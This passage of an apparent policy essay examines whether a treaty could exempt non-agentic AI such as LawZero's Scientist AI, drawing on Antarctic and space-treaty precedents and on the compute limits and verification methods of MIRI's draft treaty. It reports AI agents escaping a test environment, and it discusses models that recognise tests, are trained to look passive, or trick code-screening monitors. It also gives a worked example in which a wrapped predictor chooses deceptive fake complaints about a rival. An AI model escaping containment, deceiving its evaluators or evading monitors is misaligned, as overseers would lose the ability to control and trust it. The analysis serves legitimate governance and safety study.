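Governments could instead challenge the surveys legally. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the protocol lets one side take a dispute over Article 7 to binding settlement without the other's consent, after a year of failed consultation. No government has tried this against Russia. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told Walters that Russia was "manifestly" prospecting. A tribunal would have the company's reports as evidence, but it could also rule that the surveys are research, which would give Russia's position more authority.

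### What kind of erosion this is

The United States justified its satellites by widening the meaning of "peaceful" in space law, but no government has openly done the same with the Antarctic rules. China does not claim a right to take military measures at Zhongshan, and Russia does not claim a right to prospect. Each says its activity is of a kind the rules permit, and outsiders cannot easily disprove this by looking at the equipment.

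Calling a survey scientific protects the rules better than openly redefining them would, because the state still accepts that prospecting is banned. But that protection could weaken if the parties know that a company has announced a search for oil prospects and still treat its surveys as research year after year. A lawyer could eventually argue that the parties agree on a wider meaning of "scientific research". The Foreign Office's 2024 statement that there was no evidence of a breach supports that argument, although the British committee's objections count against it.

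A purpose test also discourages openness. The best evidence against the Russian surveys came from the operator's own publications. According to Walters, the subsidiary stopped posting regular expedition reports after protests in Cape Town drew international attention. The ship kept sailing, but outsiders now know less about the purpose of its voyages.

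## Proposals to permit non-agentic AI while restricting agents

The Antarctic mining ban exempts scientific research without defining it. A treaty that restricted AI agents and exempted non-agentic AI would need to define what it exempts. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his non-profit LawZero have worked out in some detail what a non-agentic AI might be. Another group has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, but its restrictions don't depend on whether an AI is an agent.

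### Intelligence without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its question-answering component uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Both should track their own uncertainty. Suppose the data equally support two theories, one giving a drug a 90 per cent chance of working and the other 10 per cent. The system should answer 50 per cent instead of picking one theory and giving a confident answer.

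Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview, divide agency into three parts:

- intelligence, the ability to learn, remember and reason
- affordances, the actions open to a system
- goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others

A system is agentic to the extent that it has a lot of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree. A weighing scale has almost no affordances, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it chooses moves that make winning more likely. Scientist AI is supposed to have great intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. A treaty drafter can see from this definition which properties to look for, but would still have to decide how much of them to allow.

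LawZero wants to keep goals out of its model by changing both the training data and the training method. People write with purposes, so a model that imitates their text may pick up their drives. LawZero would label most text as something that somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The data would record that the company made the claim on a certain date, and the model would have to estimate separately whether the product was safe.

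The training method is "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a model for what happens after someone uses its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as choosing between two trained versions by checking which version's predictions worked out better in use.

### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue mathematically that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model. They call the question-answering part the Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a limit that the designers set. Their main theorem is an upper bound:

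probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained, randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. The bound is reassuring only if C × R is small.

The paper predicts that R will be tiny because the harms it considers require many co-ordinated mistakes. For example, suppose a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to wrongly approve 10,000 critical replies, 100 for each user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. The paper also predicts that C will be small, because training never rewards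 real-world outcomes and so gives dangerous Predictors no direct advantage.

That figure depends mostly on the independence assumption, which is doubtful because a single blind spot about slow manipulation could cause thousands of wrong approvals at once. The paper calls the number illustrative and does not use independence in the theorem. It also acknowledges that nobody can directly compute C or R, although testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors.

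Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The later paper specifies what the labelling of data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and the two main quantities in its theorem are unknown. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, calls the framework a "fundamental shift" in developing safe AI, which is generous given these gaps. The paper's safety argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, and agents that people build on top of a Predictor.

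### A draft treaty based on compute and research topics

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The draft bans the development of superintelligence and limits computing power and research to prevent it. It measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

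| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using listed techniques only |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |
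| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |
| Research on better general-purpose training, decentralised training or better AI chips | Controlled or prohibited |
| Research on specific applications | Permitted and encouraged |

The draft's definitions, training limits and research rules contain no exemption for non-agentic AI. The draft defines AI as a system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". Because of the word "or", a system that only makes predictions also counts as AI.

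The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A developer of Scientist AI might argue that a system with no means of acting could plan such a thing but never execute it. The draft largely closes off that argument by requiring the parties to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove a developer's purpose, whereas Russia's critics have to prove the purpose of its Antarctic surveys.

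The draft also permits some agents. The technical body may grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, which plan and act in the world, as well as for safety evaluations, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. The list of permitted research includes robotics for specific tasks.

A powerful Scientist AI would be harder to develop under the draft, because officials would have to decide to allow it. Training one above 10^24 FLOP would need an exception. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on the approved list, which would not include LawZero's new method until the technical body added it. Even research on that method might count as improving general-purpose AI.

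Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose compute as a measurable substitute. Numerical limits also leave less room for argument about wording. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The disadvantage is that a compute limit becomes outdated, as a limit on camera lenses would. According to an estimate cited in the draft, the computation developers need to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. This is why the draft restricts research as well as training.

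The draft treaty's research rules are easier to interpret broadly than its numerical limits. They permit research on specific applications, such as "scientific discovery", if it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. "Scientific discovery" is about as broad as "scientific research" in the Antarctic protocol, and a laboratory could describe a general reasoning model as a tool for discovery. But the draft creates a body to decide which research is restricted, whereas in Antarctica each state judges for itself. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's executive council, could each veto that body's decisions.

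The two countries could therefore widen the permission only by acting together, and other parties would have no vote unless they joined the council. The two space powers likewise settled the scope of the peaceful-purposes clause between themselves in 1966.

### The precedents in the commentary

The commentary draws heavily on arms control. The model for the preamble is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The quoted passage says that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties "for peaceful purposes". The commentary compares its monitoring of chips to the inspections that check whether countries use nuclear materials peacefully. It thus borrows the arrangement that lets states use a dangerous technology if they accept supervision.

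Other treaties are precedents for particular mechanisms. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the precedent for inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. The promise not to interfere with satellites and other national means of verification comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the commentary also cites SALT I, the INF Treaty and START I. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required governments to scrap warships, which shows that states have accepted limits below what they already had.

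The paper finds a protocol on blinding lasers too weak a precedent. The protocol prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and the paper objects that similar wording would not stop anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. An exemption for systems that are "not designed to be agents" would have the same gap, because Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about goals that models pick up without anyone intending it.

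Scher and colleagues cite another proposal that does use autonomy as a criterion, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He defines AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and would apply the strictest rules to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that lack one of these qualities would face lighter rules. A Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, so it would probably face lighter rules but would not be exempt. Aguirre also wants to limit compute, and those limits would apply to a large predictor even if it were entirely passive.

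### How a predictor can become part of an agent

Suppose a treaty restricts agents but exempts any AI that only answers questions. A company wants its app to become the most downloaded in the country by the end of the year. It rents an exempt predictor and writes a short program that does the following:

1. List several things the company could do next.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the app is to reach first place if the company does it.
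3. Carry out the option with the highest probability, using the company's email, advertising and bank accounts.
4. Record what happened and start again.

Suppose the predictor estimates a 12 per cent chance of success for buying advertisements, 19 per cent for cutting the price and 31 per cent for posting hundreds of fake complaints about a rival. The program picks the highest number, which a spreadsheet could do, and posts the complaints. The predictor has reported its estimates accurately and has no stake in the result, but the two together pursue a goal, adapt to events and deceive people.

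In symbols, the program chooses the action *a* that maximises P(goal | history, do(*a*)), where do(*a*) means that the company carries out the action. A simple goal-seeking agent chooses in the same way. The predictor supplies the intelligence, the company's accounts supply the affordances, and the instruction to choose the action with the highest probability supplies the goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that the software around a text predictor can easily make it goal-directed.

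An exemption could widen through this gap without anyone changing its wording. At first an employee might approve each step. Later she might approve fifty at a time, and eventually look only at the ones the program flags. The predictor would be the same throughout. Its developer would say it sells forecasts, and the app company would say its own program contains no AI. If firms in many countries did this, their governments would have little reason to object, and a lawyer could later cite their practice as agreement that the exemption covers such systems. This inference is untested because no such treaty exists, but American satellites gained acceptance in a similar way.

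If inspectors examined only the predictor, a feature test would miss the arrangement because the predictor has no tools, and an activity test would miss it because the predictor only produces probabilities. The rule would have to cover the predictor and the program as one system.

LawZero's safeguards would help only partly. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public users to factual questions and bar them from asking how an agent would behave, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. The app company asks about the effects of its own actions, so the restriction may not apply. A second copy of the system would screen out questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm. It might stop the fake complaints, but it would presumably let through the price cut and much of the rest of the plan. Bengio and colleagues concede that many individually acceptable answers could add up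 to a larger harm, and that anyone using the system would have to check for this.

The draft treaty would not clearly stop the company either, because writing such a program does not involve a training run. The draft relies instead on keeping the available models too weak to be very dangerous. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

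### Guardrails and unarmed satellites

LawZero also proposes putting the predictor inside agentic systems as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and the surrounding software could then block the patch.

Bengio and colleagues give an exact rule for when the guardrail should withhold an answer, and suggest a similar one for actions. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit (the log-odds of an event with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))). Suppose the risk of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 2 in 1,000 if it answers. Answering raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so with a limit of 0.5 the system withholds the answer,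 even though harm remains unlikely. The rule assumes that doing nothing is the safe option, which would not be true of a system controlling an aircraft in flight.

A predictor used as a guardrail resembles a GPS satellite. The satellite would pass a test that checks only for weapons on board, but its signals guide bombs, as they did over Serbia. The predictor takes no action of its own, but it could make an agent safe enough, or apparently safe enough, for a company to release. Bengio and colleagues count enabling the safe deployment of agents among its benefits. A treaty that exempted guardrails without restricting the agents they monitor could therefore increase the number of agents in use.

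A guardrail differs from GPS, which makes a bomb more effective, because it can only block actions an agent would otherwise have taken. If agents are going to exist anyway, a good guardrail should reduce the harm they do. This is the best reason to permit one, and it is stronger than any argument for a satellite that aims bombs.

But a guardrail needs the same ability that the app company exploited. To screen an action, it must estimate the probability of harm if the action is taken, P(harm | history, do(*a*)). If the user replaces "harm" with "first place in the app store" and picks the action with the highest probability instead of rejecting actions with high ones, the guardrail becomes a planner. LawZero cannot remove this ability from the predictor without making it useless as a guardrail. LawZero can only control which questions people may ask and what software may do with the answers.

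### The plan for safe agents

Bengio intends Scientist AI to become more than an adviser. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, in April 2026 that his approach to safe superintelligence relied on a "non-agentic foundation". According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of the interview, he sees Scientist AI "first as an independent guardrail, later as the basis for agents". The 2025 paper had already listed helping to build superintelligent AI more safely as one of Scientist AI's uses.

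This is a reasonable research plan but an awkward basis for an exemption. A treaty that exempted "Scientist AI" by name might end up exempting agents if LawZero kept the name as the design changed. Developers of other systems could also claim the exemption by pointing to a non-agentic predictor inside their agent.

Bengio and colleagues answer that they would put whatever agency a system needs into ordinary code that people can read and audit, and have the predictor check its actions. Today's agents may acquire goals in training that nobody can find among their billions of parameters. The goal of the app company's program, by contrast, is written in one line of code, which an auditor could read if the company had to show it.

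### Whether useful prediction leads to agency

Sceptics doubt that a predictor can be very useful and stay non-agentic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete systems that only advise. Agents do not have to wait for a person to act on each answer, and they can learn faster by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run.

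Scientific research is an example of why this might be so. When two theories fit the data equally well, a human scientist would want an experiment to decide between them, but a Scientist AI averages their predictions and doesn't look for one. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can use the system's predictions to design experiments, so research does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. Research probably doesn't need that kind of training, but a program that repeatedly picks and runs the most informative experiment has the same structure as the app company's program, with knowledge as its goal. The system stays non-agentic in practice only if people choose and run the experiments, which is slower.

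Another worry is that the predictor itself might learn to influence the world, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose depositors trust a system's forecasts about a bank. If the system publishes a 90 per cent chance of failure, they withdraw their money and the bank very probably fails, whereas if it publishes 5 per cent, they leave their money in and the bank very probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to give.

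Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a system could choose between such forecasts without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues also allow the software around the predictor to choose the safer forecast under explicit, audited rules. That is sensible, since few people would want a bank to fail because the system had to stay neutral. Yet a system that follows such a rule is choosing between outcomes, so a strict definition of "non-agentic" would have to exclude it or make an exception.

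LawZero has better answers to the claim that the predictor will secretly acquire goals of its own. A model can predict what a thief will do without having the goal of stealing. In his November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. Consequence-invariant training also does not directly push a model toward becoming one.

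These replies are plausible, though the evidence for them is still theoretical. They address goals hidden inside the predictor, while the argument from competition is about what people will build around it. Even if LawZero's theorem holds and C × R is tiny, the app company could still attach its program to a perfectly honest predictor.

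## What inspectors could check in an exempt AI project

An inspector who examined only the app company's predictor would find nothing wrong with it. To judge whether an exempt system is non-agentic and stays that way, inspectors would also need to know how its developer trained it, what tools it can use and what people do with its answers.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has several articles on verification. A later paper by its first author, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), lists 28 methods governments could use to check the treaty's research rules. Some help to find secret projects, while others monitor declared organisations, check what chips are doing or keep dangerous models and know-how from spreading. Both documents are meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, and neither offers a way to tell a predictor from an agent, so the idea that their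 methods could be applied to agency is an inference.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. An exemption would avoid part of this problem, because a developer would have to declare a project to get permission for it. But permission would give the developer a good reason to hire the experts and buy the chips that a forbidden project needs. American officials had a similar worry in 1958, when they found that a peaceful space programme could yield missile test data.

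### Chips

Under the draft treaty, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors at these sites could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun computations the operator had declared. If the inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

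Such measurements can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training, so inspectors could prevent training by linking the chips with slow cables. But the measurements reveal little about whether a model is an agent, because the chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is forecasting rain or planning how to deceive a competitor.

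Rerunning computations is more informative, because it can link a declared training method to the resulting model. The operator would hand over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages, and inspectors would repeat some stages to check that each saved copy leads to the next. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 stages and hides forbidden training in 20 of them. Inspectors who repeat 100 stages at random have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20, using a tenth of the computation of the original run. This assumes that they know about the whole run and that the developer can't fake the records.

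Small experiments would escape these checks. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide.

Chip monitoring could reveal when a company is training and at what scale, but governments would probably worry more about their military and intelligence sites. At those sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This concession is sensible, but it gives governments a reason to call an AI site sensitive.

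### Training objective, code and data

Training code contains the objective, the rule by which training rewards a model. The objective matters for a design like Scientist AI, whose developers promise never to reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Code that rewarded the model when a customer's sales rose would break that promise, but code that rewarded it for assigning a high probability to what a document actually said would not.

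Scher suggests having an AI screen all the code at high-risk organisations and report only whether it breaks the rules, so human inspectors don't have to see proprietary details. Inspectors would have to make sure the review covered all the code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI or given it a reason to sabotage the check.

Even authentic code can mislead inspectors, because the same code can produce a predictor or an agent depending on the training data. A developer could train a model to predict the next step in thousands of recordings of agents booking flights and running programs. The objective would still be prediction, but the model would learn how to act. Inspectors would therefore need to know what data the developer used, but Scher finds that methods for proving this need more research before anyone can rely on them.

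Training data can also show whether a developer taught a model to pass a test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of the safety group Palisade Research argues that only access to such data can show whether a company trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. A developer seeking an exemption could similarly train a model to look passive.

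Code and data are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person familiar with past evaluations as saying that companies' trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap would be large if an exemption depended on the training method, because inspectors would need to examine the same method the company wanted to keep secret.

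### Tools and logs

A system's affordances are easier to check. Inspectors can list its tools, accounts and network permissions, then try to reach the internet from inside it. If they fail, the system may still have a way out that they missed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A predictor without goals would have no reason to look for such a gap, but inspectors cannot assume that a system has no goals, because that is what they are trying to establish.

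A bigger difficulty is that the tools may belong to a customer, as in the app company's case. Inspectors could see that arrangement in the predictor's query log, but a guardrail's log might look similar, since both contain questions about the effects of proposed actions. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need the customer's record of whether its software then blocked the dangerous actions or carried out the most promising one.

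A customer could also spread its questions over several accounts or disguise them. Scher notes that users, or the models themselves, might trick the software that screens queries. In October 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

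Logs expose more about ordinary people than any other evidence because they contain medical questions, legal troubles and business plans. Scher favours automated screening that sends material to a human reviewer only when necessary. That would protect most users' privacy but make inspectors more dependent on software that someone might trick.

### Staff and research plans

Inspectors can rarely tell from equipment what its owner intends, but an engineer may know that managers plan to turn the exempt predictor into an agent. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher notes that the United States has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, and that five or more employees from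 different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way.

Signed statements take little effort to obtain, but Scher considers them ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A developer can file a research plan in good faith that is out of date a year later. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, so there may be fewer human witnesses.

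Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective way to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

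Inspectors who relied on plans and interviews would have to read confidential documents. A rule like the American one of 1961, which barred foreign observers in Antarctica from reading secret papers, would make this check useless. Access to such documents also exposes a company's strategy and its employees' lives. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for surveillance or political repression.

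### Why inspectors would have to return

A military base in Antarctica takes months or years to build and needs shiploads of materials, so an inspection every few years has a fair chance of finding it. But a programmer could connect an approved predictor to email and a bank account in an afternoon.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code calculated from all its parameters. If the developer retrained the model, the fingerprint would change, and inspectors would notice on their next visit. The fingerprint would not change if somebody gave the model new tools, and it would not help inspectors find a copy on another computer. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive.

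Retraining a copy might not take a large data centre either. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which training needs no approval. The draft also doesn't require a cluster of that size to be registered. A developer could therefore do a good deal of retraining without notifying anyone.

One answer is to make chips run only models on an approved list. Scher lists this method but says the closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. The method would work only on chips that inspectors were already monitoring.

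The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. These searches might catch someone removing a rack of chips, but a developer could erase a model or send it abroad over a network in much less time.

The United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection, so either could protect its own laboratories. In Antarctica, any consultative party can inspect without asking the others. The challenge inspection procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Scher notes that no country has yet used its right to request an inspection under that procedure in the convention.

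### What outsiders can see in late 2026

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their work, and at least one has let an outsider publish unfavorable findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

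In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to admit independent "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did the same. Evaluators wanted this access partly because companies had often brought them in only shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

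Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. These exclusions would matter greatly in checking an exemption, because customer data could include queries that show someone using a predictor as a planner.

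OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Infobae reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and may interview only employees OpenAI selects. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

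The other three have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The limits on Apollo support this criticism.

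No law required either company to make these arrangements. In September, leading AI companies signed a document at the White House that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes its steps as voluntary. The companies also choose their examiners. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

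Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had binding powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations it can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

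But the Commission checks compliance with the AI Act, which has no category for non-agentic AI. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. Both exemptions depend on purpose, so European regulators may have to decide what counts as "scientific research" in AI, which governments have failed to do in Antarctica.

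### Rules without a measure of agency

Inspectors could have all this access and still lack an accepted test for agency. LawZero defines agency by three properties that come in degrees, but nobody has agreed how to measure them together or what score would make a system an agent. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that moving from a model to a whole system adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative about other settings.

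These problems make a negative result especially weak evidence. If a model pursues no goals in a hundred tests, it may have none, it may have recognised that it was being tested, or the testers may not have found a situation in which it would pursue them.

Defenders of an exemption can reply that a treaty can regulate what a system is able to do and how it is trained, rather than measure its agency. For example, it can forbid an exempt system to send messages, spend money or learn from the real-world results of its answers. Inspectors can look for each of these without deciding whether the system has goals. The Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions similarly applies regardless of their purpose.

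This reply is largely convincing for declared projects, though the substitutes would sometimes misclassify a system. A simple program that adjusts a greenhouse's heating acts on the world and learns from the results, but few people would want to ban it as a dangerous agent. A model trained only to predict text can still write a plan for someone else to carry out. New training methods will also appear that no list mentions, so whoever updates the list would in practice decide what "non-agentic" means.

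## What the cases share, where they differ, and a draft AI clause

The table below compares six rules that limited a place or a programme to peaceful or scientific use. The value column is a rough judgement of how much states stood to gain from what each rule excluded, or would have excluded on its strictest reading.

| Case | Wording | Who decides | Inspection | Value of the forbidden use | Outcome |
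|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit | "Peaceful" in resolutions, undefined; the treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction | Each state | None | High | "Peaceful" came to include military satellites; no known nuclear weapon in orbit |
| Moon | "Exclusively for peaceful purposes", with a list of banned military activities | Each state | Visits after notice, never used | Low so far | No known military use; meaning disputed |
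| Japan | "Peaceful purposes", which the sponsor explained as non-military | Formally the Diet, in practice the cabinet | None | Low in 1969, high by 1998 | Cabinets relaxed the rule in stages; the Diet replaced it in 2008 |
| Space station | "Peaceful purposes", undefined | The partner that provides each part | None under the clause | Moderate | Each partner can apply its own meaning |
| Antarctic military ban | "Peaceful purposes only" and no "measures of a military nature" | Each state, but others can inspect and publish | At any time, without consent | Apparently low | Inspectors have reported no base; doubts about antennas |
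| Antarctic mineral ban | No mineral activity "other than scientific research", undefined | Each state, unless another takes it to a tribunal | Weak for survey ships | Low now, uncertain later | No mining; surveys disputed |

### Wording

Several cases fit the idea that wording decides the outcome, with clear rules holding and vague ones loosening. The Antarctic Treaty bans military measures in general, and no government claims a right to take them there. Resolutions on outer space left "peaceful" undefined, so American officials supplied a definition that suited their satellites. Rules that name an object or an act have the best record. As far as anyone knows, no state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit or set one off in Antarctica.

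Japan is the main evidence against this explanation. Everyone in the Diet could know what "peaceful" meant in 1969, yet the cabinet still found ways around the definition in 1985 and 1998. The definition was in a speech, not in the resolution, so better drafting might have helped. But the armed forces would have wanted satellites anyway, and a tighter text would probably have forced the open vote of 2008 sooner. That would have been better, because the Diet would have decided instead of officials.

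The Antarctic mineral ban is strict except for one exemption, for research, which it doesn't define. The ban has held, since nobody mines in Antarctica, and the whole dispute is about what counts as research. If an AI treaty had a strict rule on agents and a loose exemption, disputes would likely also be about what the exemption covers.

### Inspection

Antarctica has the strongest right of inspection and the best record, but the two may not be connected. One station there went 37 years between ground inspections. The Moon rule and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit have held without any inspections.

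Earlier agreements also worked without inspectors. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers limited their battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring guns, because nobody could seriously doubt the facts. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that spies and press reports could reveal new construction, and use the case to show that states need inspectors only when they cannot see enough from outside.

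Inspection might still have prevented violations, though nobody can count them. A government considering a secret radar in Antarctica would have known that foreign observers could arrive at any time, and might have dropped the idea for that reason.

### Interest

A sceptic would say that states kept these promises because they gave up little by doing so, and that wording and inspection had little effect. A military base in Antarctica would have been remote and expensive to supply. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could hit each other with missiles from their own territory and from submarines, so polar launch sites would have added little. On this view, sixty inspections found no military base because nobody wanted one. Likewise, the Moon rule has held because nobody has tested it. No one has been to the Moon since 1972, and no army has yet had a use for it.

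The other cases fit this pattern too. The space powers refused to limit orbit to non-military use when they already had valuable satellites there. Japan kept its strict rule while its armed forces had little use for space, then relaxed it as that use grew. On the space station, the United States was the partner that wanted military research, and it kept the right to judge whether uses of its own laboratory were peaceful. In the table, the value column matches the outcomes better than the wording and inspection columns do.

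The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, generalises the point, mocking the assumption that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It also complains that Washington often avoids confronting violations in order to protect the negotiating process. But an agreement can also serve a state's interests. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and finds all of them in President Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 missile-defence treaty.

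Interest is the best single explanation of the six outcomes, but it has two weaknesses. First, it is circular if the only evidence that a base had little value is that nobody built one. Second, some governments did think Antarctica might have military value. In 1958 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted territory there, and the southern countries feared missiles there. The treaty settled the matter before anyone found out whether the continent had such value.

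Interest also explains little about how governments behave once a rule becomes inconvenient. Japan put its first spy satellites under a civilian office to reconcile them with an existing rule. Russia's state geological company stopped mentioning oil prospects and called its surveys scientific. The temptation remained in both cases, but the rules affected what each government was willing to do or admit.

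### Why inspection is hard to accept
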